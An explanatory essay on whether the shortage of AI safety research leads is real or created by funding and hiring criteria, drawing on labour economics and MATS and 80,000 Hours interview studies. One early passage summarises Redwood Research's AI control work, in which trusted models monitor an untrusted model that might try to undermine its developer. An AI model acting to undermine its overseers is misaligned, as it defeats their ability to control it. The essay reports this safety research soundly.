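# Is the shortage of AI safety research leads real, or made by funding and hiring criteria?

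## What a research lead does and who decides who becomes one

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, and of technical methods that might prevent it. Most AI safety researchers work on safety teams at companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI; at nonprofits or small firms, often with fewer than thirty staff; in university groups; or independently, on grants. The field is small. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the branch that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The field has grown quickly since then.

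AI safety organizations have said for years that they lack people who can set a research direction and supervise others in it, though they do not lack applicants. Critics reply that people who could lead already exist, but employers and grantmakers turn them away or never give them the money to start.

### From a question to a program

A research lead chooses a research direction, turns it into projects and supervises the people who carry them out. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide for newcomers, takes its account of the role from Rohin Shah, who now heads the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind. In his account, leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, while contributors do so mainly by carrying projects out quickly. The roles overlap, since leads still run experiments and contributors still decide what to try next. Shah also counted people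 who work alone as leads. That definition is too broad for this dispute, because employers complain about a lack of supervision at least as much as a lack of ideas.

Researchers at Redwood Research, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, asked how a company could safely get useful work out of a capable AI model that might be trying to undermine it. Choosing that question over others is the first part of a lead's job. The second is narrowing it, because it sounds too large for anyone to work on. Redwood's researchers divided models into trusted ones (typically weaker) and untrusted ones, and wrote procedures, called control protocols, for using the two together. In one such protocol, a trusted model reads what the untrusted model writes and flags anything suspicious. Their first paper on the subject showed how to score a range of protocols for both safety and usefulness. With that scoring method,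 one person can design a new protocol while another plays the hostile model and tries to beat it, and neither has to settle the large question first. The question has then become a research agenda, a set of linked questions and methods that can occupy a team for a year or more. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Shah in December 2025 which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named this work.

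Somebody also has to recruit the team, read its results every week and decide what comes next, which limits how large a group can get. Ryan Kidd wrote in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that Redwood shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers.

A lead also has to decide when to stop one line of work and move people to another, usually on thin evidence. In 2023, for example, Hobbhahn praised Redwood for causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. By the time of Shah's interview, the Redwood work Shah singled out was control. Kidd points out that alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with most sciences: an experiment on today's models seldom shows whether a method will work on later ones. New kinds of AI system can also change the threat a project addresses before the project ends.

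All of this costs money, and outside a company the lead usually has to raise it. Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" for new groups of up to five people, which would cover salaries, computing and office space for about a year at $100,000 to $300,000 per person. A team of five would need $500,000 to $1.5 million, and would have to raise money again about a year later.

### Mentors, research managers and directors

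Much of the published evidence is really about three other jobs that overlap with the research lead's. Much of that evidence comes from MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS runs fellowships of roughly three months, during which newcomers, called scholars, work under a mentor.

A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises fellows or junior staff. Many mentors are leads who assign parts of their own research agendas, but a mentor can also supervise a project within someone else's agenda. A mentor in a fellowship doesn't have to raise money for anyone's salary for the following year.

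A research manager keeps researchers productive through planning, feedback and people management, but does not choose the research direction. Daniel Filan, a research manager at MATS, spends most of his time talking with scholars and their mentors, helping them communicate with each other and discussing what a scholar should do next. Scholars estimate that research management helps them get 18 percent more done on average. Each manager has about six scholars, so the gain comes to roughly one extra scholar's output (6 × 18 = 108 percent), though Filan is unsure the scholars' estimates can be taken at face value. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), a newsletter post from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, says that people often do not need to be great researchers to manage research well, and that former project managers and executive coaches can do it.

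The director of an organization hires, budgets, deals with funders and has overall responsibility. The director is usually also the research lead in a group of five, but they can be different people in a group of fifty. Hobbhahn suspects that people who can both build an organization and steer a good research agenda are fairly rare.

Reports of a "leadership shortage" cannot simply be added together. After talking to Kidd, who co-directs MATS, 80,000 Hours listed separate shortages of research managers, executives who have run teams of thirty or more, and founders. None of these is a count of missing research leads. One good founder might fill two of the gaps, and a new executive might fill none of the research ones. The word "leadership" is also too broad to show what an employer wants. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team called managers the most important role it was hiring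 for, but it wanted people enthusiastic about its existing agenda. Whoever took the job would have been a leader in a sense, but would not have set a new direction. A team member described the role in a reply to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), MATS's first report on what employers want.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The same MATS report introduced three types of researcher, and later writing on the shortage relies heavily on them. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory about advanced AI to experiments that people can run now. The report's examples include Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger. Iterators are strong experimentalists who work quickly, mostly within existing agendas. Ethan Perez is the central example, and others include Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Amplifiers know enough to be useful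 as researchers but contribute most by managing, organizing and communicating. MATS puts its own staff in this group.

The examples don't support treating "Connector" as another word for research lead. The 2022 career guide presents Olah, along with Christiano, as a model of a lead who sets good, novel agendas, yet MATS classes Olah as an Iterator. Perez and Nanda, also classed as Iterators, aren't junior staff who need instructions either. yams and colleagues say that few people fit one type purely, and that Iterators with enough experience often do well in roles shaped for Connectors. Low demand for Connectors and a large supply of would-be Connectors are therefore weak evidence that demand for leads is low or that leads are plentiful. An Amplifier who runs other people's projects well is a research manager, and becomes a lead only when they take over choosing the direction.

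### Four routes and their gatekeepers

Inside an AI company, managers decide who leads research. At DeepMind in 2022, both Research Scientists and Research Engineers could lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators that it was worth pursuing, but the company expected only the scientists to do so and required a doctorate for their title. Anthropic used a single title for both kinds of staff. What managers look for changes with the company's needs. Shah told Wiblin that his team had come to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to find the ideal approach and write a paper about it. Research taste, the ability to tell which directions and projects are worth the time, still matters there, but software engineering has become more important relative to it. Someone gifted at setting research agendas is therefore not the obvious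 person to promote in such a team. In a small nonprofit, the founder decides. Most of these groups exist to pursue one person's idea, so someone with a different idea may have little opportunity to pursue it.

A faculty post takes the longest to reach. University departments appoint professors largely on their research record and letters of recommendation, and AI safety employers have no veto. Departments also require a doctorate, so a doctoral admissions committee makes the first decision years earlier. For a top-twenty doctoral program in machine learning, the 2022 guide's very rough estimate of a competitive record was one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as about third author. A new professor gets students to supervise and wide freedom over what to study.

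Doctorates matter on the company route too. Most people who lead research projects have one, even where it isn't required. According to the guide, this is because doctoral study teaches skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, but employers' trust in the credential could also explain the pattern. The guide also counts ten people without doctorates who, as of April 2022, were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding. These cases show that the degree is not strictly necessary, but they are far too few to estimate how many others employers passed over.

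On the independent route, the gatekeeper is a grantmaker, who investigates and recommends grants for a foundation or fund. The main grantmakers work for Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which supplies the largest share of the field's philanthropic money, and for smaller bodies such as the Long-Term Future Fund. They read the proposal, review the applicant's past work and judge whether the research direction is promising. These grants let recipients choose a question but seldom pay for anyone for them to supervise, so they cover about half of a lead's job. Hobbhahn argues that they also select for people who can tolerate the risk, since almost nobody with a family or an established career will take a short grant over a salary.

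Founding an organization requires agreement from funders and the first employees. A philanthropic funder looks at the agenda, the team and whether the founders care about safety for the right reasons; a venture capitalist also wants a product. Hobbhahn thinks many people would join quickly if somebody else committed first, and he advises groups of two to five to try working together for half a year before making anything permanent. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders, and that this partly explains the shortage of founders because it drives would-be founders away. Both Hobbhahn and Kidd had founded organizations of the kind they want more of, and both disclose that interest.

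### What the two sides claim

Kidd's 2023 memo is the best short argument that the shortage is real. He starts from the premise that the field should pursue many different agendas at once, because time may be short and because agendas that would fail for different reasons are less likely to all fail. More contributors can speed up an agenda that somebody already leads, but each additional agenda needs another lead. Leads are also harder to train, because they need long contact with alignment researchers, who are scarce, whereas a programming bootcamp can grow by hiring machine learning tutors, who are abundant. A lead must also understand the threat well enough to notice when the work no longer addresses it, since little else will reveal the problem. As evidence, Kidd cites the small number of new organizations despite massive interest, and the example of the Machine Intelligence Research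 Institute (MIRI), an old alignment nonprofit that had long frozen its hiring. When one new researcher joined, MIRI immediately hired five more people.

That case suggests that contributors were waiting for someone to lead them. It also suggests that a new lead makes a difference only when an institution backs that person, as those who attribute the shortage to funding and hiring criteria argue.

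People often conflate two explanations for a shortage. The scarce-ability explanation is that few people could ever run a productive independent research program, whatever the funding or hiring criteria. The slow-formation explanation is that many people could, but only after years of supervised practice, and supervisors are also scarce. Kidd's memo mostly gives the second explanation. So does Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), which describes alignment as "mentorship-constrained" but acknowledges that people occasionally do great work without a mentor.

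Hobbhahn gives the strongest version of the filtering explanation, the view that enough capable people exist but hiring or funding decisions keep them from leading. He says he knows many people without leadership experience who could competently run an agenda for three to ten researchers, though they would make mistakes as they grew into the job. In his view, they would not need an original agenda at first, because a new group can spend a year replicating or extending other people's work while it develops its own ideas. He argues that little is lost if the group fails, since most of its members would otherwise have done no safety research. He also thinks nobody predicts well who will turn out to matter, so funders should support a range of people.

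His numbers are weaker evidence than they look. He guessed that talent exceeded available places by a factor of 2 to 20. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one covers people who could contribute within half a year with decent mentoring. Neither figure estimates how many people could lead, and the higher one depends on the mentors whom the other side calls scarce. He bases his claim about leads on candidates he knows.

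Much of the disagreement is about what happens when an inexperienced person leads. Hobbhahn expects small mistakes that teach something. Kidd's reasoning implies that a team under a weak lead could work for a year on something irrelevant and never find out. Still, Kidd holds parts of both views. He called leads the principal bottleneck in 2023, and in 2025 he was asking the field to make new organizations easier to start.

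"Filtering" covers four separate claims. The first is that employers rely on narrow credentials and references, and so miss capable people who lack a doctorate, well-placed publications or a recommendation from someone the employer trusts. The second is that grantmakers avoid risk. Hobbhahn suspects that funders grew cautious after disappointing bets such as Open Philanthropy's large early grant to OpenAI, which became one of the main companies racing to build general AI. The third, a common one, is that funders and employers choose people who will extend the directions they already favour. This puts anyone with a new direction at a disadvantage, although developing new directions is a large part of a lead's job. The fourth is that there is too little startup money for a new group's first year, whatever the grantmaker thinks of the applicant.

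Rejected applicants often cannot tell whether a grantmaker wanted to fund them but lacked the money, or thought them too great a risk. A larger budget would help founders in the first group but not the second.

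## How a real shortage would differ from one made by selection

Economists say an occupation has a shortage when employers want to hire more people than are willing to do the job at current pay and conditions. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, add that the gap must last, because even a healthy labour market has some empty posts while employers and workers look for one another. An employer who offers too little will have empty posts however many capable people there are. If pay can move freely, the gap should close on its own, since higher pay attracts more workers and leads some employers to manage with fewer.

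Complaints of a shortage can last for years. Economists worked out one reason in the 1950s, when American employers said they could not find enough engineers and scientists.

### Why posts can stay empty for years

Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, used engineers' pay to test whether there was a shortage of engineers. If demand had been outrunning supply, engineers' salaries should have risen faster than other people's. Instead, they fell by about a third relative to the average employee's earnings between 1929 and the early 1950s, so Blank and Stigler saw no shortage over the period as a whole. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, replied that complaints of a shortage began only after the Korean War, and that engineers' relative pay had recently begun to recover. They also explained how posts could stay empty while pay was rising.

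In their account employers react late. A company that cannot fill a post raises its offer gradually, and by the time the offer is high enough to have filled last year's posts, demand has grown again. They called the result a dynamic shortage. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, put the process into equations. For a single occupation, the number of empty posts climbs from zero towards a limit:

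empty posts = e ÷ (m × k)

Here e is the number of posts employers add each year at unchanged pay, m is the number of posts by which one extra dollar of pay narrows the gap between demand and supply, and k is the number of dollars by which each empty post raises pay per year. As an invented example, suppose that employers add ten posts a year, a $10,000 rise narrows the gap by five posts, and each empty post pushes pay up by $400 a year. The number of empty posts then settles near 50, and pay climbs by $20,000 a year for as long as demand keeps growing. This is a real shortage, and it can occur even if the ability to do the work isn't rare. If each empty post pushed pay up twice as fast, there would be 25 empty posts, and pay would still climb by $20,000 a year.

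Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, gave several reasons for the delay. Salary surveys show only broad ranges, so employers don't know how much to offer, and company rules often cap the offer anyway. An employer who underpays also keeps much of its experienced staff for a while, which hides the mistake. Some employers, such as American public schools, could not react at all because they paid every teacher on one scale. They could not offer mathematics teachers more, so unqualified people taught many of the classes. Folk called this a controlled-price shortage. An AI safety nonprofit that cannot match an AI company's pay would have the same problem, and might well describe it as a lack of talent. *How to Define Labour Shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, cites research finding that Russian firms that complained of shortages paid lower wages than others and did not respond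 by raising wages or training more people.

Rising pay doesn't prove a shortage of leads. In Arrow's equations, workers of different kinds can partly replace one another, so growing demand for one kind raises the pay of the others. Pay for safety research leads could therefore rise because AI companies are bidding for machine learning researchers of all kinds, even if safety groups wanted no more leads than before.

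Vacancies are no easier to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) warned that they do not by themselves show a shortage. They can also miss one because, as Köllő and colleagues point out, many firms stop creating posts when they don't expect to find people with the right skills. This matters more for research leads than for most workers, because some leads would found new organizations, and those positions are not advertised. Vacancies also wouldn't measure the shortage Kidd describes. He argues that the field needs more leads because it ought to pursue more agendas, which is a shortage relative to a goal. Blank and Stigler recognized this meaning of "shortage" but declined to test for it because there was no agreement on the goal.

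### "Too few people above our bar"

An organization that turns away hundreds of applicants while its research lead post stays empty may have plenty of people willing to do the job at the pay offered, but it thinks they would do it badly. Folk listed this complaint, the "limited pool of ability", separately from shortages caused by pay that is capped or slow to rise. A higher salary may attract capable people who now work elsewhere, but it does not quickly make anyone more capable.

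The bar, the level of apparent quality below which an employer or funder rejects an applicant, is also partly a choice. An employer who always wants the best 2 percent of applicants will find them scarce however good the applicants become. Blank and Stigler noted in a footnote that people who complain about the training or ability of a profession's members are usually implying that the profession has too many members. An AI safety employer could describe the same applications as a shortage of good candidates or a surplus of weak ones.

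Barnow and colleagues expect an employer in a real shortage to do at least some of the following: recruit more widely, raise pay, train people, or lower the minimum qualifications. For research leads, an employer's refusal to lower the qualifications is only weak evidence that the shortage isn't real. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that employers who accept less able scientists may get more errors and need more managers to oversee the work. Kidd's worry about teams under weak leads is another reason not to lower the qualifications. Leaving the post empty may then be better than filling it, and a careful employer would keep the same qualifications even in a real shortage.

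Whether the employer is right to refuse depends on how many good candidates it is rejecting and what it would cost to try them.

### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to lead research and that 50 of them could do it. (The numbers in this example are made up.) The employer screens them, perhaps with a CV, references, a work test and interviews, and accepts 60 percent of the 50 and 4 percent of the other 950. That makes 68 people, of whom 30 can lead and 38 cannot. Of the 932 people the employer rejects, 20, or about 2 percent, could have led.

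The 20 lost leads are about 2 percent of the people the employer rejected but 40 percent of everyone who could have led. The employer can therefore truthfully say that about 98 of every 100 people it rejected could not have done the job, and critics who cite the 40 percent are also right.

In practice, neither side knows that 20 capable leads were rejected, and they couldn't learn it from the employer's records. Suppose instead that only 32 of the applicants could lead, and that a much better screen passed 30 of them and 38 others. The employer would see the same 1,000 applications, 68 trials and 30 successes as before, but it would have lost two leads instead of 20. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to find out what the rejected applicants could do.

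A high success rate among the people hired does little to show whether a shortage is real, because the employer may still have turned away many good candidates. Taylor and Russell (1939) calculated how a hiring test changes the share of good hires. If half the candidates are good enough and test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with later performance, 84 percent of hires succeed when an employer takes only the top tenth, against 50 percent if it hires at random. Yet in every hundred candidates, that employer turns away about 42 of the 50 good ones. A perfect test would still turn away 40, because there are only ten places. Nearly all the loss in this example therefore comes from the number of places, and a better test would hardly reduce it.

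### What a lower bar costs

If the employer in the invented example loosens its screen to pass 80 percent of the able candidates and 12 percent of the rest, it accepts 154 people, 40 of whom can lead. It gains ten leads by running 86 more trials. If a trial means paying one person for a year at $300,000, the top of the range Hobbhahn gave for a new group, the extra trials cost $25.8 million, or about $2.6 million per added lead, compared with $680,000 for each of the first 30. The employer's success rate also drops from 44 percent to 26 percent, which will look like a decline in judgment to anyone who counts only the failures.

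Finding a lead may still be worth $2.6 million. A lead with a team of five directs more than that in two years, on Hobbhahn's highest figure, and a funder with money but nobody to give it to should be willing to spend a lot on finding someone. The cost is very sensitive to the base rate, the share of candidates who could lead. It also depends on what counts as a trial, since a candidate with nobody to supervise does only part of a lead's job. The table shows the effect of loosening the screen in the same way at three base rates. In the fourth column, each trial gives the candidate a team of five for a year, at $1.5 million. The last column is based on each trial taking up a fifth of an established lead's working year.

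| Potential leads per 1,000 candidates | Extra trials per added lead | Cost per added lead, $300,000 trials | Cost per added lead, $1.5 million trials | Supervisor's years per added lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.6 | $6.2 million | $30.9 million | 4.1 |
| 50 | 8.6 | $2.6 million | $12.9 million | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | $1.4 million | $6.9 million | 0.9 |

People who disagree about the bar may therefore agree about the screen and differ only in their guess at the base rate. They may also disagree about how much a failure costs, as Hobbhahn and Kidd do. If failed trials produced useful work worth half their cost, the price in the middle row, with $300,000 trials, would fall from $2.6 million to $1.4 million. If each failure instead ran for two years before anyone noticed, the price would rise to $4.9 million.

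The supervisor's time is harder to price, because a field that is short of leads cannot buy more of it. In the middle row, the field gives up about 17 years of established leads' work to gain ten new leads. That is worthwhile if the new leads work for a decade, but not if the field needs results within two years. With only 20 potential leads per 1,000, each new lead would have to work for about four years to make up for the time spent finding them. A more accurate screen would ease this trade-off, and psychologists have measured how accurate the common hiring methods are.

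A single employer may decline to try out newcomers even when the trials would be worth their cost to the field. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models an industry in which employers can learn how talented someone is only once that person is on the job, and rival employers learn it too. An employer who tries newcomers pays for every failure, but must raise the salary of anyone who turns out to be excellent or lose them to a rival. Newcomers could cover the cost of their own trials by working for almost nothing, but they cannot afford to. Employers therefore bid too much for people with a record and try too few people without one. Mediocre incumbents keep their jobs, and proven people earn a lot partly because so few others have had a chance to prove themselves. David Autor (2026), in lecture slides also called *Superstars and Mediocrities*, asks how much of the scarcity of talent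 is "scarce discovery versus intrinsic scarcity", which is very nearly the question in dispute about research leads.

There is some evidence that employers hire experienced people who are less able than the novices they could have hired. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) uses four decades of performance records from a sports labour market. Of the experienced people hired by new employers, more than a fifth were less able than the average recent novice, and around 40 percent fell below the hiring threshold that would have been best for the workforce in the long run. However, replacing those 40 percent with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations, and sports results reveal ability much sooner than alignment research does.

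Terviö's reasoning also fits companies better than grantmakers. A foundation that cares about the whole field loses little when a lead it discovered moves to another safety group, so it ought to fund trials that a company would not. If grantmakers avoid these trials too, they must have another reason, such as a low estimate of the base rate or a dislike of visible failures.

### Three explanations and their predictions

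Scarce ability, slow formation and filtering each imply something different about the number of candidates who could lead, which is 50 in the example. If ability is scarce, that number stays small whatever anyone does. If leads form slowly, it grows as candidates get years of supervised practice. If funding and hiring criteria filter out capable candidates, it is already large enough.

All three can be partly true, and one can cause another. If an employer wrongly rejects a candidate, that person misses the practice the job would have given and may really be unable to lead a few years later.

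| Observation | Scarce ability | Filtering | Slow formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and vacancies | Pay for proven leads stays high; posts stay empty even at high salaries | Pay for proven leads is high; posts stay empty despite capable applicants, or nobody funds the posts | Pay rises, then eases after some years as trainees mature |
| New leads after funding rises | Few, however long one waits; employers mostly bid for the same people | Many within a year or two if money was the obstacle; few if the same criteria govern the new money | Few at first, more after several years if supervisors have time |
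| People accepted just above the bar | Most fail to lead well | Many succeed, perhaps about as often as people far above the bar | Most struggle at first and improve under supervision |
| People rejected just below the bar | Few lead well later, even with other backing | Many lead well once somebody else backs them | Some lead well years later, mainly those who found a supervisor |
| Experienced outsiders | Few succeed, apart from exceptional people | Many succeed soon after somebody hires them | Many succeed after a period of learning the field, sooner than juniors do |

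Pay and vacancies are the least useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. If Terviö is right, filtering raises the pay of proven people just as a real shortage does. A fall in pay several years after a wave of training would favour slow formation, but only if demand had not also fallen.

The response to new funding is more useful evidence, provided one waits long enough. Bound and Morales (2016), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, note that the supply of scientists and engineers barely responds to demand in the short run because people have to be trained first. The delay can be much longer. Folk found that engineers' pay rose relative to other occupations for about a decade, yet in 1964 a smaller share of male students was starting engineering degrees than before. If a year or two of new money produced few new leads, that would therefore count against the claim that capable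 founders are already waiting for grants. It would provide little evidence on whether leads take a long time to develop, or on the effect of employers' criteria if the same people had applied them to the new money. The funding also has to last. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, warned that it is destabilizing to add scientists without adding jobs for them at least ten years out. A capable researcher who expects the jobs to disappear has good reason not to spend years training for them.

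Candidates near the hiring bar provide the most useful evidence about whether to move it. In the invented example, 86 people are near misses, who fail the strict screen but pass the loose one. Ten of them, or 12 percent, are potential leads, compared with about 1 percent of the 846 who fail both screens. A researcher who followed 50 rejected applicants picked at random would expect to find one potential lead, and might conclude that the employer had chosen well. A researcher who followed 50 of the near misses would expect to find about six.

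Rejected candidates' later careers are better evidence of mistaken rejections than of correct ones. If a rejected candidate goes on to lead good research elsewhere, the employer made a mistake, or at least the person needed only time. But a candidate who never leads anything may have lacked either the ability or the money and mentor that came with the job. Comparing people accepted just above the bar with those far above it avoids this problem, because both groups got the chance. If the two groups do about as well, the bar is probably too high, or the screen is measuring something that matters little.

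Experienced outsiders, such as a professor who has run a laboratory in another field for ten years, already have the practice in leading research that junior researchers lack. If most of them led good safety research soon after being hired, it would be hard to argue that the ability is rare, although professors are themselves a highly selected group. If most of them failed, general experience of leading research would seem insufficient. They might lack an understanding of how advanced AI could cause harm, and their failure would not show whether they could learn that in a year or two.

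## What employers and funders say in interviews

Most of the published evidence that research leads are scarce comes from interviews with people who hire or fund researchers. MATS has run two interview studies. It began the first one to check the often-repeated claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck.

### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, and promised every interviewee anonymity. They published what they took to be the consensus, without counts, so a reader can't tell how many interviews support a given finding. The interviewees included funders, social scientists and policy experts as well as senior researchers and heads of organizations. Kidd, who edited the study, described the sample more narrowly in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive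 Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, calling the study a survey of 31 lab leads and hiring managers.

The ranking of needs depended on the type of organization.

| Type of organization | Most wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers | They had a large backlog of experiments |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder already supplied the ideas |
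| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | Somebody had to manage the growing staff and their projects |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors | Funders preferred proposals within existing directions |

MATS inferred the last row from what funders said about proposals. Academics also put Iterators first, but they valued Connectors more than the companies or small groups did. Few organizations wanted to hire a Connector, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

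The claim that prompted the study was, according to yams and colleagues, "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations whose leaders had no time to spare, and even these often needed soft skills more than new insight. Several managers at growing groups had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They preferred to hire someone cooperative who knew a little about AI safety, because the existing leaders could supply the vision. In this report's terms, these groups were short of research managers.

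One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem for reading the table as a measure of how many leads the field needs, because a group built around one person's agenda has no use for a second, even if the field would gain a lot from one. yams replied that the study had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations.

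In the same discussion, yams reported that many interviewees had asked for about fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. yams estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. By that estimate, fifty Iterators would need five to ten managers, so the request for ten is at the top of the range. These employers thought they had enough ideas to occupy dozens more people but too few managers.

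Funders who supported independent researchers told MATS in 2024 that they had plenty of talented applicants. Kidd was less positive in early 2026, when he told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that other funders look for good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed and find very few. But he also thought that some projects that deserve money don't get it, and that a lack of money is not necessarily the reason. He said a researcher can win a funder's trust with an excellent paper and a reference from a leading scientist, but a would-be founder has no comparable route. His explanation is partly about how funders filter applicants, though he has done a great deal to publicize the shortage.

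### From few supervisors to strict hiring

For its second study, in the last quarter of 2025, MATS had John Teichman interview 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS warned that the result was a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

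Teichman argues that the shortage starts with supervision, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, and extra money doesn't change that. A group whose supervisors are already busy can't train a promising newcomer, and a bad hire would use up time it cannot spare. So it hires only people who need little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute immediately. It also relies heavily on references from colleagues it trusts, and as a result many capable juniors cannot get in.

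This argument also implies that strict hiring perpetuates itself, because the juniors these groups turn away miss the practice that might have made some of them supervisors. Much as in Terviö's model, each employer may be acting sensibly while the field as a whole trains too few leads.

Fast growth makes the problem much worse. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. He said teams growing that fast ask whether a candidate is worth the extra management and could soon manage others. In his view, the limiting constraint is the supply of people who can quickly become research leads.

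Suppose a team of 30 has three leads, each supervising nine people. (These numbers are invented.) To triple in a year at the same ratio, the team needs six more leads, so one in ten of its 60 new members must be leading others before the year ends. If it grew by 20 percent a year, it would need one new lead about every year and a half. The fast-growing team could therefore face a severe shortage even if a tenth of good researchers could eventually lead, because few would be ready in time. This resembles Arrow and Capron's dynamic shortage, except that the delay comes from slow training instead of slow pay rises.

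The team in the example could also give each lead more people. Kidd says managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people each, and one at Anthropic had 18. With 18 people per lead, the team would need two new leads instead of six. MATS's argument depends on how many juniors a lead can take on before supervision gets worse, but MATS doesn't give that number. The shortage is severe if the limit is nine, but much of it disappears if 18 works nearly as well.

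Nearly everything Teichman's interviewees reported is also compatible with the filtering explanation, in which strict criteria came first, kept able people from gaining experience, and so left the field with few supervisors. Employers would give much the same answers whether the strict criteria caused the shortage of supervisors or resulted from it. Seeing what employers do when they have supervisors to spare would help show which came first.

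MATS did find a few cases of this kind. Some larger, established organizations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. Their supervisors were underused for reasons unrelated to applicants' ability. MATS doesn't report how many organizations were in this position, but a handful could matter a good deal, because large organizations probably employ many of the people best able to train others.

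Employers also told Teichman that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell reliably whether a researcher is independent or does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. These requests are partly compatible, because four weeks may be enough to see whether somebody writes good code and gets on with a team. It takes longer to find out whether they can choose a worthwhile next project, which matters more for a future lead.

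### The expected rise of the Connector

At the time of the second study, technical organizations still strongly preferred Iterators. But most interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over the daily work of running experiments. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and skill in directing AI systems to rise. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors, because they noticed when the code was badly designed.

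If the forecast is right, the low demand for Connectors in 2024 is a poor guide to how many leads the field should train. The leads employers will want in late 2027 would need to be gaining experience already, and employers who now hire only for speed at experiments will not be preparing them. The forecast would be wrong if AI systems also learned to choose research directions well.

But there is little reason to trust this prediction much. In 2024, interviewees' predictions differed. When a reader asked how well the first study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed it, though he thought the three types were still useful. In January 2026, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. Both predictions could come true, since a skill can gain value without becoming the one employers most often hire for. But the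 two predictions would lead a training program to pick different people.

### Other surveys, and how independent they are

Research managers came first on the list of gaps that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. The organization said this was because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. The list also included executives, founders, mid-career professionals who can oversee work done by AI, and people willing to take support roles.

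An earlier survey, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), asked 38 leaders of AI safety groups which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. The published list was different: people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Research leads were not on it, but that is weak evidence that they were easy to find. The sample covered policy as well as technical work, the published list was a short selection for job hunters, and employers who recruit leads through personal contacts may not think of them as applicants.

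BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard something closer to the complaint that leads are scarce. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, it spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They mainly struggled to find people who care about AI risk and can "own and lead work independently". BlueDot's composite profile of a research lead describes someone who asks questions that open up new directions, but who is also a recognized expert with publications and a strong professional network. An employer who insists on the recognition, publications and network is asking for someone who has already had the chance to lead.

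BlueDot also noted that these groups have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with motives besides pay. Part of what these groups describe may therefore be Folk's controlled-price shortage. BlueDot has an interest in the matter, since its article ends by recommending its own course.

Job advertisements offer a rough check on what employers and funders say. In Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), 1,571 postings called for research skills, and 148 of those (4 percent of all postings) also called for management skills. About one in eleven research jobs therefore involved management, which is roughly the ratio one would expect if a lead supervises ten people. Among 349 leadership posts such as director or head, only 8.6 percent listed research as a main skill, which fits the demand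 for executives that 80,000 Hours reported. Zurek expects that the data leave out many senior posts, because organizations often fill them privately.

In late April 2026, Zurek gathered everything she could find from the previous three years on hiring needs in AI safety. Mainly because of MATS's second study, she accepted that technical groups lack senior researchers who can mentor juniors. She found only anecdotes about leaders and founders, and no systematic data that confirmed or refuted a lack of leaders. She knew of no incubator (a program that helps people start organizations) that had published anything about a lack of promising founders. She guessed that the field needs more leaders and more founders, but thought it possible that there are enough potential founders and too little support for them. She added that a real shortage might go unnoticed because, when an organization cannot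 replace a departing leader, one of its researchers may take over out of a sense of duty, so nobody outside sees a vacancy.

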